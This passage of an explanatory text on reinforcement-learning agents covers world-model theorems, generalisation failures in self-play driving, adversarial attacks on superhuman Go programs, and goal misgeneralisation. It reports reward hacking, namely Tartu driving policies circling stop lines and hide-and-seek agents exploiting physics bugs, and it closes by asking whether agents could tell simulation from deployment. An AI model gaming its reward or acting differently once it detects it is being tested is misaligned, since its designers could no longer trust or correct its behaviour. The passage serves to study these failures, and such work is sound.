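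Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the good regulator theorem of 1970 is just a fixed rule from states to actions, which could give the same action in every state. By that definition, a heater that is always on would contain a model of a room that always needed heat. Yet the theorem is often quoted as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

### Random policies and hidden states

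Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the premises. The first is that the policy picks one definite action. An agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half of the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. When policies can be random, the theorem therefore needs a failure rate below 0.5, and it gives a weaker bound. With 50 trials, P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.25, the error can be up to about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

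Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The robot can choose between "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for the next s pushes". If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, a perfect agent prefers the first bet when s is 4, because the chance of four failed pushes is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. It prefers the second when s is 3, because the chance of three failed pushes is 0.7³, or about 0.34. These two choices alone are enough to infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

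The other premise is that the agent observes the full state, but the theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that can't tell where it is can wander at random and will eventually push the door the required number of times. Its only real decision is which button to press first, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that training can't separate two worlds that look the same. The goals in Cifuentes' result refer to true states, so rewarding an agent for achieving them would reveal something about those states, and the two worlds would no longer produce the same record. Cifuentes concedes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might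 also invalidate the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a different result for goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. Nayebi allows random policies and assumes only that the agent does well on average.

When one outcome of a bet has a probability of at least 75%, an agent that bets against it gives up at least two thirds of the achievable success rate. If the agent gives up only 2% of that rate on average over all its bets, it can make this mistake on at most 3% of them. If half of all its bets have an outcome this likely, it chooses the wrong side on at most 6% of those.

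Such bets show which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not by how much, since it would make the same choice at 60% as at 90%. If the alternative is a lottery with known odds, the point at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so its average success rate across the two is at least a third below the best achievable. To do better, it has to remember something that distinguishes the histories.

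This requirement applies only to differences that affect the bets. For example, the agent with the cart of unknown mass could win every bet about its empty cart without any information about the mass.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the premise that an agent performs well on every goal. Suppose an agent without memory falls 5% short of the best possible success rate on some goal. If its new goal is to achieve the old one 14 times in a row, returning to the start each time, its success rate drops below half of the best possible. So unless an agent is perfect, no fixed limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. This argument doesn't refute Richens and colleagues' theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it makes it less likely that real agents meet the premise for long goals.

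Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their bets compare neighbouring exact counts, such as 14 openings in 50 pushes against 15. For a certified transition and m trials, the error bound is

$$
\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta} P(1-P)
$$

With 50 trials, P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is about 0.044, while the original theorem's is 0.075. The second term of this bound doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows, so the original bound is tighter at 500 trials.

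The certification procedure checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, which the auditor must already have from a simulator or from measurements. The auditor can therefore use the procedure to find out where an agent's information is reliable, but not to learn about a world that nobody has measured.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write. Like the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, it planned with an explicit model.

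An agent that fails certification may still have good information but plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a different world in which the same choices would be good. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a false model or is using a true one badly.

### When two hidden worlds need two memories

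In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is in one of several worlds, or "domains", but isn't told which.

A cart's steering might work normally in half of all episodes and be reversed in the other half. A gentle bend near the start reveals which, and a wrong guess there does little harm. A long straight corridor then leads to a junction where the cart must turn left. The junction looks the same in both kinds of episode, but the correct command differs.

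The theorem requires that any nearly optimal policy reaches the junction with at least some probability ρ. It also requires that the good actions there are entirely different in the two domains, and that every good action is worth at least g more than every other action. The value gap is g, and ε is the most that the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible in either domain. The agent's memory on arrival varies from episode to episode, so it has a probability distribution in each domain. Yamin and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least

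$$
\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_A} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_B} g}
$$

Total variation is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The factor γᵗ is the discount on rewards at the time the agent arrives, which may differ between domains A and B.

Suppose the cart always reaches the junction, the discount there is 0.9 in both domains, the value gap is 1 and the agent falls short by at most 0.1. The bound follows in three steps:

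1. A wrong command costs at least 0.9, so the cart can give one at most 11% of the time in either domain.
2. It therefore gives the command that is right for normal steering at least 89% of the time when the steering is normal, and at most 11% of the time when it is reversed.
3. The junction looks the same either way, so only memory can cause this difference. The two distributions of memory must differ by at least 89 minus 11 percentage points, or about 0.78.

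The best possible guess of the domain from the agent's memory would then be correct at least 89% of the time. If the agent fell short by 0.45 or more, the bound would be zero, because an agent can reach that level of performance by guessing at the junction.

The memory doesn't have to differ if one action is good enough in both domains. A Tartu car that drives gently, for example, can do well without remembering anything about friction.

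A memory could distinguish two domains with a single bit and contain nothing about how either works. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition under which it must contain more. Suppose we add goals whose value equals the probability of a particular next state. If the agent's memory is enough to estimate these values to within 0.05, any two histories that leave it with the same memory must have nearly the same transition probabilities. A decoder can therefore use the memory to recover the local probabilities that the added goals measure, with an error of at most 0.1.

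The condition is demanding. Yamin and colleagues don't prove that good performance produces a memory of this kind, so the second theorem doesn't follow from the first.

### A fork with swapped controls

Both results were tested in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent is told which arm to reach. In some episodes the commands "up" and "down" are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals whether they are. An agent that commits to an arm at random succeeds half the time.

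The table gives averages over eight training runs. The probe predicted the domain from the agent's internal activity when the agent returned to the fork. The decoder predicted the next state from the same activity and the agent's action. The last column gives the error from always guessing the most common next state.

| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy on return | Decoder error | Error from guessing |
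|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Window of three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, with previous action as input | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. When the researchers gave it the domain as an input, it succeeded every time. A recurrent agent with the same input succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents' failures probably come at least partly from training difficulties rather than from the domain being hidden.

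Among the agents with memory, the one with the highest success rate also had the highest decoder error. Doing well at the fork is different from having a memory from which the transitions are easy to decode, as the two theorems' separate conditions suggest.

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any agent. This is consistent with the first theorem. An agent that can't yet know which domain it is in must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two, so it can't be close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply to that visit. ForkWorld has nothing like the cart's early bend, which removes this problem.

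### What the theorems require of a driving policy

Gigaflow's driver doesn't satisfy the premises of the recovery theorems. Its inputs can't express a goal such as "brake at this junction fifty times, and have the car behind you stop at most twenty of those times". The driver also can't return to every earlier state, because a collision ends its drive.

Reaching a single destination is a goal of depth 1, where Richens and colleagues' bound gives no information. Their proof about one-step agents doesn't apply either, because a destination can be hundreds of steps away. The driver may contain a lot of information about traffic, but these proofs don't show that it must. As Harwood and colleagues' calculation showed, a policy can be perfect for one reward and still reveal very little about its environment. AdA, which receives a different task in every episode, is closer to the kind of agent the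 theorems describe.

Gigaflow's policy has no memory, so the memory theorem implies that it can be nearly optimal only if its simulated world rarely contains situations that look the same but require different actions, or if mistakes in those situations matter little. The policy's benchmark scores are high, but they don't measure how close it is to optimal.

Even an agent that met every premise could lack causal knowledge. Nayebi gives an example that we can picture as a lamp with two buttons. In one version, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether the lamp lights. In the other, the toss decides which button lights it. Either button works half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are identical. Suppose somebody presses a button and the lamp lights. The other button would also have lit it in the first version, but not in the second. Transition probabilities alone may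 not answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a car would have avoided a crash by braking earlier.

Richens and colleagues also note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Each theorem here applies to a particular family of worlds and goals. An icy road with a friction coefficient of 0.2, for example, is outside the Tartu simulator's range, so none of the theorems would apply to such a road even if an agent were nearly optimal in that simulator.

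## How trained agents behave in conditions they never met

An icy road with a friction coefficient of 0.2 never occurs in the Tartu simulator, and neither does a police officer who waves cars through a red light. Both would be new to the policy, but in different ways. Suppose we describe each simulated drive by a list of factors, such as friction, traffic density and the duration of red lights, and the simulator draws each factor from a range. A drive after deployment can then be new in three ways:

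- It can combine familiar values in a new way, as when a bus turns left in dense traffic while the traffic lights are off.
- A factor can have a value outside its trained range, like the friction of the icy road.
- The drive can involve a factor that the simulator doesn't have, like the police officer.

New combinations of conditions are unavoidable. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, more than ten times the number of episodes in Gigaflow's training run.

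How new a condition is for a policy also depends on what the policy senses. Gigaflow's simulator has no traffic cones, but it represents every static obstacle as an immobile vehicle. A cone would therefore appear to the policy as a parked car slightly smaller than any it trained with. A one-minute red light is far outside the trained range but looks ordinary to a policy without a clock. If an officer gestured at a red light, the policy would respond as it does to any red light, because its input doesn't include gestures.

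*TerraZero*, a paper from Applied Intuition, found that a driving policy trained only on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right, did about as well in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as a policy whose training maps included Singapore. The two scored 0.747 and 0.748 for how closely their traffic resembled recorded human traffic. The paper concludes that the policy follows the lanes around it instead of a fixed rule about sides, so a left-hand road is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Each score averages only about 100 scenes, so small differences mean little, but a policy that always kept right would have scored far worse. Gigaflow's training maps included mirror images, which turn right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic.

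### How limited training hides part of a visible task

An agent that was perfect in training can fail in a new situation, even one from the same distribution as its training situations. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure if the robot reads it correctly.

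With enough practice, the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training rewards relying on the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

The map leaves nothing out, so this is not a sensing problem. But the training zoos are compatible with several ways of reading maps, and the robot can't tell which of them is right for the new one. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct reading as a hidden state and call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" meaning that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. An episode of it works as follows:

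1. Start from everything the agent could learn in training, D, and the probability of each possible environment M given D.
2. Draw one environment from this distribution and keep it fixed for the episode.
3. Let the agent act in it. The agent observes the current state but not which environment was drawn.

They prove that a policy's average reward in this imaginary problem equals its expected reward in the new situation:

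$$
J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, J_M(\pi) \mid D \,\right]
$$

where J_M(π) is the expected reward of policy π in environment M. The result requires that the initial probabilities be right, meaning that the true environment really was drawn from them.

### The agent that repeats its wrong guess

In their first experiment, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and then guesses again for the same picture. A correct guess ends the episode. The researchers trained the agent with DQN, the method DeepMind used for its Atari player.

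On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or gave the same wrong answer at every step. It had learned the right answer to each training picture, so having a second guess ready earned it no extra reward. Two modified agents matched the original agent in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

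Suppose that, given its training, an agent should assign a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress. Suppose also that an episode ends after 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 8 |
| Pick one of the three at random each time | 2.0 |
| Pick each label with its own probability | 1.9 |
| Best strategy without memory | 1.7 |
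| Shirt, then coat, then dress | 0.5 |

An agent without memory can't cross off labels, so it has to draw each guess afresh. If it says label y with probability q(y) and the label is correct with probability p(y), the expected number of wrong guesses, ignoring the 20-guess limit, is

$$
\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{q(y)} - 1\right)
$$

The expected number of guesses is smallest when q(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), which means guessing "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. The agent guesses unlikely labels more often than their probabilities would suggest, because otherwise it would take very long to guess them when they are right.

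Process of elimination requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses, even though every picture fully determines its label. More generally, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best behaviour in a new situation usually depends on what has already happened in the episode. It may include actions that wouldn't be the best choice in any of the possible environments, such as looking through the windows. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to an agent's actions doesn't reliably solve this, because the agent should vary its actions only where it is uncertain.

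### An ensemble as a partial remedy

In practice nobody can list all the environments that fit an agent's training. Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with a method called LEEP. It draws several overlapping samples of the training levels and trains one policy on each. The policies disagree most where the training levels leave the right action open. The method combines them by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescaling:

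$$
\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}
$$

If one policy always heads left for the exit and another always heads right, the combined policy tries both directions. During training, a penalty also keeps each policy close to the combined one.

The researchers tested LEEP, which combines four policies this way, on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played new ones. LEEP clearly beat ordinary PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its results on new mazes got worse during training and ended below those of its random starting policy. LEEP's results did not decline in this way.

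The combined policy still has no memory, so it can try different guesses but can't rule out the ones that fail. Ghosh and colleagues describe using four policies as a crude approximation that may be hard to improve at scale. Resampling the training levels can only reveal uncertainty about things that vary among them, so if no level has a locked door, all four policies may respond to one in the same way, by walking into it.

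### Gigaflow on three unfamiliar tests

With no further training, Gigaflow's driver ran on three benchmarks that other groups had built. Each earlier system had been designed for or trained on the benchmark it ran on.

| Benchmark | Task | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Routes of 1–3 km with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recordings from four cities | 93.8 | 92.2 |
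| Waymax | Eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score of its own, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues constructed one from progress, collisions and departures from the road.

The three tests were new to different degrees. Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the roads in that test were familiar but the traffic was new. In nuPlan and Waymax, the roads and the traffic were both new. Those two tests also take positions and traffic lights from real sensor data, which contains errors and objects that appear at the last moment, whereas Gigaflow's simulator contains only simple noise.

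In Waymax, the Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, a rate of 0.4%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them. In 104, the benchmark's own cars caused an unavoidable crash, for example by swerving into the policy's car. Another 78 scenes began with the policy's car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The remaining five, or 2.7% of the collisions, were avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the collisions.

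These results are strong evidence that the weights hold driving skills that transfer to new streets. However, the scenes in nuPlan and Waymax last at most 14 seconds, and none of the three tests took place on a real road.

The figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from a more familiar setting. The researchers filled one of Gigaflow's own worlds with 50 copies of the policy, set them all to drive safely, removed the random disturbances to their movement and made each car slightly larger in the drivers' observations. The result measures how reliably cautious copies of one policy drive among each other.

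### Why the Tartu cars scored 30

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that the University of Tartu's two policies scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, far below Gigaflow's 93. The score combines how much of a route the car completes with a penalty for each infraction.

The researchers watched the recordings and found that Tartu's policies had failed for several reasons other than the unfamiliar streets.

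In CARLA, the cars committed many stop-sign violations, partly because the simulator had never rewarded them for stopping at an empty junction. The map of Tartu used in training doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Of the 117 violations that the researchers reviewed, 62% happened when there was nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the required place. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

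CARLA penalises cars at red lights more broadly than training did. In training, a car was penalised if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. About 84% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed were of this second kind, so in those cases the cars were obeying the rule they had trained on.

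The other 16% came from a loophole. The simulated stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Doing so earned full reward in training. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It did not arise from unfamiliar conditions, and more practice in the same simulator would only have reinforced it. Gigaflow, whose lights seem to work much the same way, rarely ran red lights in CARLA, and the Tartu team could not explain why.

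Some failures do look like trouble with new conditions. The cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns they had room to complete, perhaps because Tartu has few turns like that. They also got stuck when they pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards them, because both vehicles braked and then neither moved. A policy without memory receives the same observation throughout such a standoff, much like the agent that keeps guessing "shirt". But adding memory alone didn't solve the problem, since on the standard routes the Tartu policy with a recurrent state got blocked about four times as often as the one without.

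The policy with the recurrent state was trained for 630 simulated years, about eleven times as long as the other policy's 57. But it completed only 56% of the route distance, compared with 84% for the other policy, and in Waymax it collided in 4.3% of scenes, compared with 2.2%. The two networks have different designs, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Drivers that expect to meet themselves

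In pure self-play, every moving car runs on the same policy. In 2026 several groups measured how much such a policy depends on the other cars being controlled by the same policy.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps, or about 320 simulated years. They then placed each driver in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings and varied what controlled the other cars. A driver trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Further training among copies didn't steadily improve its performance with these cars. A more detailed reward widened the gap.

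The Intelligent Driver Model is a simple rule from traffic research. A car accelerates at up to a fixed maximum rate until it nears its desired speed, and it slows down when the gap to the car in front shrinks towards a safe minimum. It stays in its lane and reacts only to what is ahead, so a human driver would find it easy to predict. But a copy of the trained policy may swerve or make room, and an agent that has only driven among copies of itself can come to rely on this.

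The driver did worst when the surrounding traffic replayed recordings of human drivers, which follow their original paths and don't react to it. Its overall score fell from 59 among copies of itself to 37 among the recordings. Part of that drop isn't due to self-play, because the copies are also easier for other planners to drive among. A rule-based planner that had never trained with other drivers fell from 29 to 21.

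According to Distelzweig and colleagues, Gigaflow has a way of narrowing this gap. All its cars share one policy, but each has its own reward settings, which the others can't observe. The simulator also makes up to 5% of the cars occasionally stop receiving information about other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. The policy therefore has to drive among cars that behave in many different ways.

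Human driving data can also help. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small network τ to imitate recorded drivers. They then train a policy by self-play with an extra penalty for straying from τ:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]
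$$

Training minimizes this loss. The last term measures how much the policy's choices differ from the imitator's in the situations the policy encounters, and λ sets the weight of that term.

After about 63 simulated years, a driving policy trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes with recorded human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training lowered the rate to 0.7%, and using 30 hours instead didn't lower it further. Severe crashes also became rarer. But the policy trained with human driving left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, so its total failure rate improved less than its collision rate. It still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes.

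One comparison supports the view that driving agents adapt to the other drivers they train with. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly among the recorded drivers. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

Simulator designers can also add the missing situations. The InterPlan benchmark turns recorded scenes into rare ones, with construction sites, accidents and pedestrians who step into the road. A self-play driver from Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42 out of 100 on it, and the best earlier system scored 64. The driver in *TerraZero* scored 71. It had trained in a simulator that fills the streets with cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, so the test scenes resembled ones it had practised. The result shows that designers can prepare a policy for rare events they anticipate, but it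 is weaker evidence about unanticipated ones.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the same company, went further in *SHRED* by giving cars, pedestrians and cyclists different physics and rewards in self-play. Their driver had the highest InterPlan score among the systems they compared. Training with this mixed traffic helped most in scenes where road users interacted a lot. When they gave all road users the same physics and rewards, the realism score of the simulated traffic fell from 0.631 to 0.604.

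### OpenAI Five against the public

Human opponents, unlike test scenes, look for an agent's weaknesses. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days in April 2019 to see whether creative play could exploit it. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the other 4,117 games. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, so the public could not test OpenAI Five against the other 100.

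This win rate is impressive evidence of broad skill, because thousands of teams surely tried things that never came up in self-play. But it averages over all opponents, most of whom had no special plan. Since 29 teams won 42 games, at least one of them won more than once. A team that finds a weakness can use it again, and OpenAI Five starts every game with an empty working memory, so it can't recall how it lost earlier games.

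### A simple trick against superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to beat KataGo, a program that had learned Go through self-play and was stronger than any human. Go should be an easy case for generalisation, because its rules are fixed and its board is fully visible, so every position is a new combination of familiar elements.

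Researchers trained a second agent, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo's weights frozen, so it could not learn to correct the mistakes the adversary found. The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The adversary doesn't play Go well in general. Its main strategy is to place a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't protect the ring until it is too late to avoid capture. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

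Self-play may not expose such a weakness because both players share it. An agent that doesn't recognise the danger to a ring is also unlikely to plan an attack on one, so its games contain few examples of the mistake being punished. More games between players with the same weakness may not change that.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training a KataGo network on positions from the known attacks, training another through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and building a third program on a different type of network. Some of these programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with further variations on the ring. The programs had learned to avoid particular versions of the trick without learning the general principle that a ring can be captured. A superhuman program therefore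 still has a flaw that a person can understand in a few minutes.

### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

A Go program that loses a ring of stones has made a mistake, but an agent can also remain competent in new conditions and use its skill for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of failure. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin.

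Researchers trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped over the gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, which nobody had intended as its goal.

Training could not prevent this, for the reason given in the earlier argument about indistinguishable worlds. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, a world that rewards touching the coin produces the same observations and rewards as one that rewards reaching the end, however long the agent practises. The behaviour the agent learns therefore depends on which is easier for its network to learn, and running to the right is simpler than looking for a coin.

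The remedy is to include training levels where the two goals require different behavior. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go and get it. This requires designers to notice that two goals coincide in their simulator, which they may not do because the agent behaves perfectly there.

CoinRun's reward was correct, since it always depended on the coin, and watching the agents in their training levels would have revealed no problem. The reward in the Tartu simulator was wrong because it allowed a car to drive around a stop line, which a designer could have noticed by watching the cars in training.

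The experiment shows which result the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, but not whether the agent has that result as a goal. An agent with a simple habit of moving right would behave in much the same way as one that somehow represents the end of the level as its target, and the result would be the same for someone who wants the coin.

### How far adaptation during an episode extends

Ghosh and colleagues' analysis suggests that an agent should handle a new situation by trying something, observing the result and adjusting. Some robots now do this while their neural network's weights stay fixed. One example is LocoFormer, a 2025 walking policy trained on randomly generated bodies. It also controlled several physical robots, even when the researchers changed their mass or disabled motors. In extreme cases, the robot fell at first and then walked better in later attempts.

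The robot can walk on a broken leg because its policy was trained on an enormous variety of bodies, some strong and some weak, and rewarded for identifying which one it had. A dead motor is an extreme value of something that varied throughout training. The policy still has to identify the change, but its weights can already produce a suitable gait, even though a person watching might conclude that the robot had just worked one out.

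Agents adapt less well to kinds of change that training rarely or never included. OpenAI's robot hand never fully made up for a joint that stopped working partway through a trial, and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent failed at a task that required using one object to move another. METTA, from 2026, failed at some robot-arm tasks from unfamiliar families.

In the terms of the epistemic POMDP, an agent that adapts uses evidence from the current episode to choose among the possibilities its training prepared it for. If a robot's body changes in a way that resembles none of them, the evidence still reaches its working memory, but the frozen weights may contain no useful response to it. Anything the robot does work out lasts only as long as its short memory, so LocoFormer can keep walking on a damaged leg only because each step provides the evidence again.

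## What an agent can know about its own training and deployment

A driving policy may act differently on a real street than in a simulator because the conditions are different. It can do this without representing the difference between simulation and reality, so the change in behavior doesn't show that the policy can tell it has left the simulator, let alone that it knows what a simulator is. Even a policy that represents the difference may not know any facts about its training, such as who runs it and why.

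### Three tests for a driver without language

Suppose a policy like Gigaflow's drives a real car, and noise in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead sometimes makes that vehicle appear to brake. The policy will brake more often than it did in simulation, but only because its inputs differ. It doesn't need to know that it has left the simulator, just as a smoke alarm can go off more often in a kitchen than in a bedroom without knowing which room it is in.

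A policy represents the difference only if something in its internal activity tracks whether the car is simulated and affects its actions. A probe alone can't establish this, because simulated and real inputs already differ, so it could separate recordings of the two kinds of drive using even an untrained network's activity. Training only in simulation also doesn't push a policy to develop such a representation, because "simulated" is true at every step.

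Now suppose the developers continue training in real cars, whose brakes respond later than the simulated ones. Braking early earns more reward on the street than in the simulator, and so far the inputs have jittered only on the street, so the policy can learn to brake early when they jitter. The developers can test what it has learned by adding jitter to the simulator. If the simulated car brakes early, the policy represents the jitter, which coincided with real streets during training, and not the street itself. A person who understood what a simulator is could also recognize one from clues that never came up in training, such as a pedestrian walking through a lamp post.

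The policy lacks language, but the main reason it can't know who trained it is that its experience doesn't depend on who ran the training. If another company had run Apple's code with the same settings, every observation and reward would have had the same probabilities, and by the earlier argument about indistinguishable worlds, so would the weights. For the same reason, the policy can't know the purpose of its training. Someone could run that code to develop a taxi or to supply traffic for a video game, and the policy couldn't learn which from any amount of practice.

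### Exploiting a simulator without the idea of one

An agent can still exploit faults in its simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained agents from scratch to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The agents observe the position, velocity and size of whatever is visible within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and 30 range sensors measure distances all around them. They can move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. The researchers rewarded them only for hiding or seeking successfully, not for handling objects.

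The hiders began building shelters after roughly 25 million episodes, and after another 75 million the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers learned to "surf" by climbing onto a box, grabbing it and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. Some hiders exploited how the simulator handled contact between objects to force the ramps out of the play area.

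OpenAI's researchers could recognise surfing as a fault because they knew how real boxes behave and what they had meant the simulator to do. The agents learned that they could ride a box they were holding the same way they learned that a box blocks the view, from what happened when they acted. They observed positions, velocities and distances, which contain nothing about computers or programmers, so they could not tell from their observations that one of these rules was a mistake.

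An agent could even learn to look for bugs in its simulator. If designers trained one across thousands of simulators, each with a different bug, it might learn to start every episode by checking whether the walls are solid, much as DeepMind's AdA learned to try out combinations of objects. It would be good at finding bugs without knowing that anyone had written them.

### How much a perfect reasoner could infer

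A much better reasoner might work out from the same observations that somebody had built its world. The best-known argument that a reasoner can learn a lot from a little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a world where the average person is far cleverer than in ours, stars begin to flicker, one per second, and over seven weeks they transmit about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. Two more grids follow at ten-year intervals. By then, scientists have worked out that the grids depict objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and have inferred much of the physics that governs those objects. Eventually they conclude that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer in the senders' world.

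Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near fully using his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

He accepts that a new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner considers possible. But ten bits can be enough to single out one theory among a thousand equally likely ones, and a single 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains about 7.4 million bits before compression.

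Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more initial weight. If ℓ is the length of a hypothesis in bits, then for hypotheses A and B

$$
\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = 2^{\,\ell_B - \ell_A} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}
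$$

A theory that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. No computer can carry out the full method, so it serves only as an upper limit.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames fit too many theories. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. All three theories predict the same frames, so the last fraction in the formula is 1 and only simplicity distinguishes them. Simplicity favours a wrong answer here, because only Newton's theory requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view.

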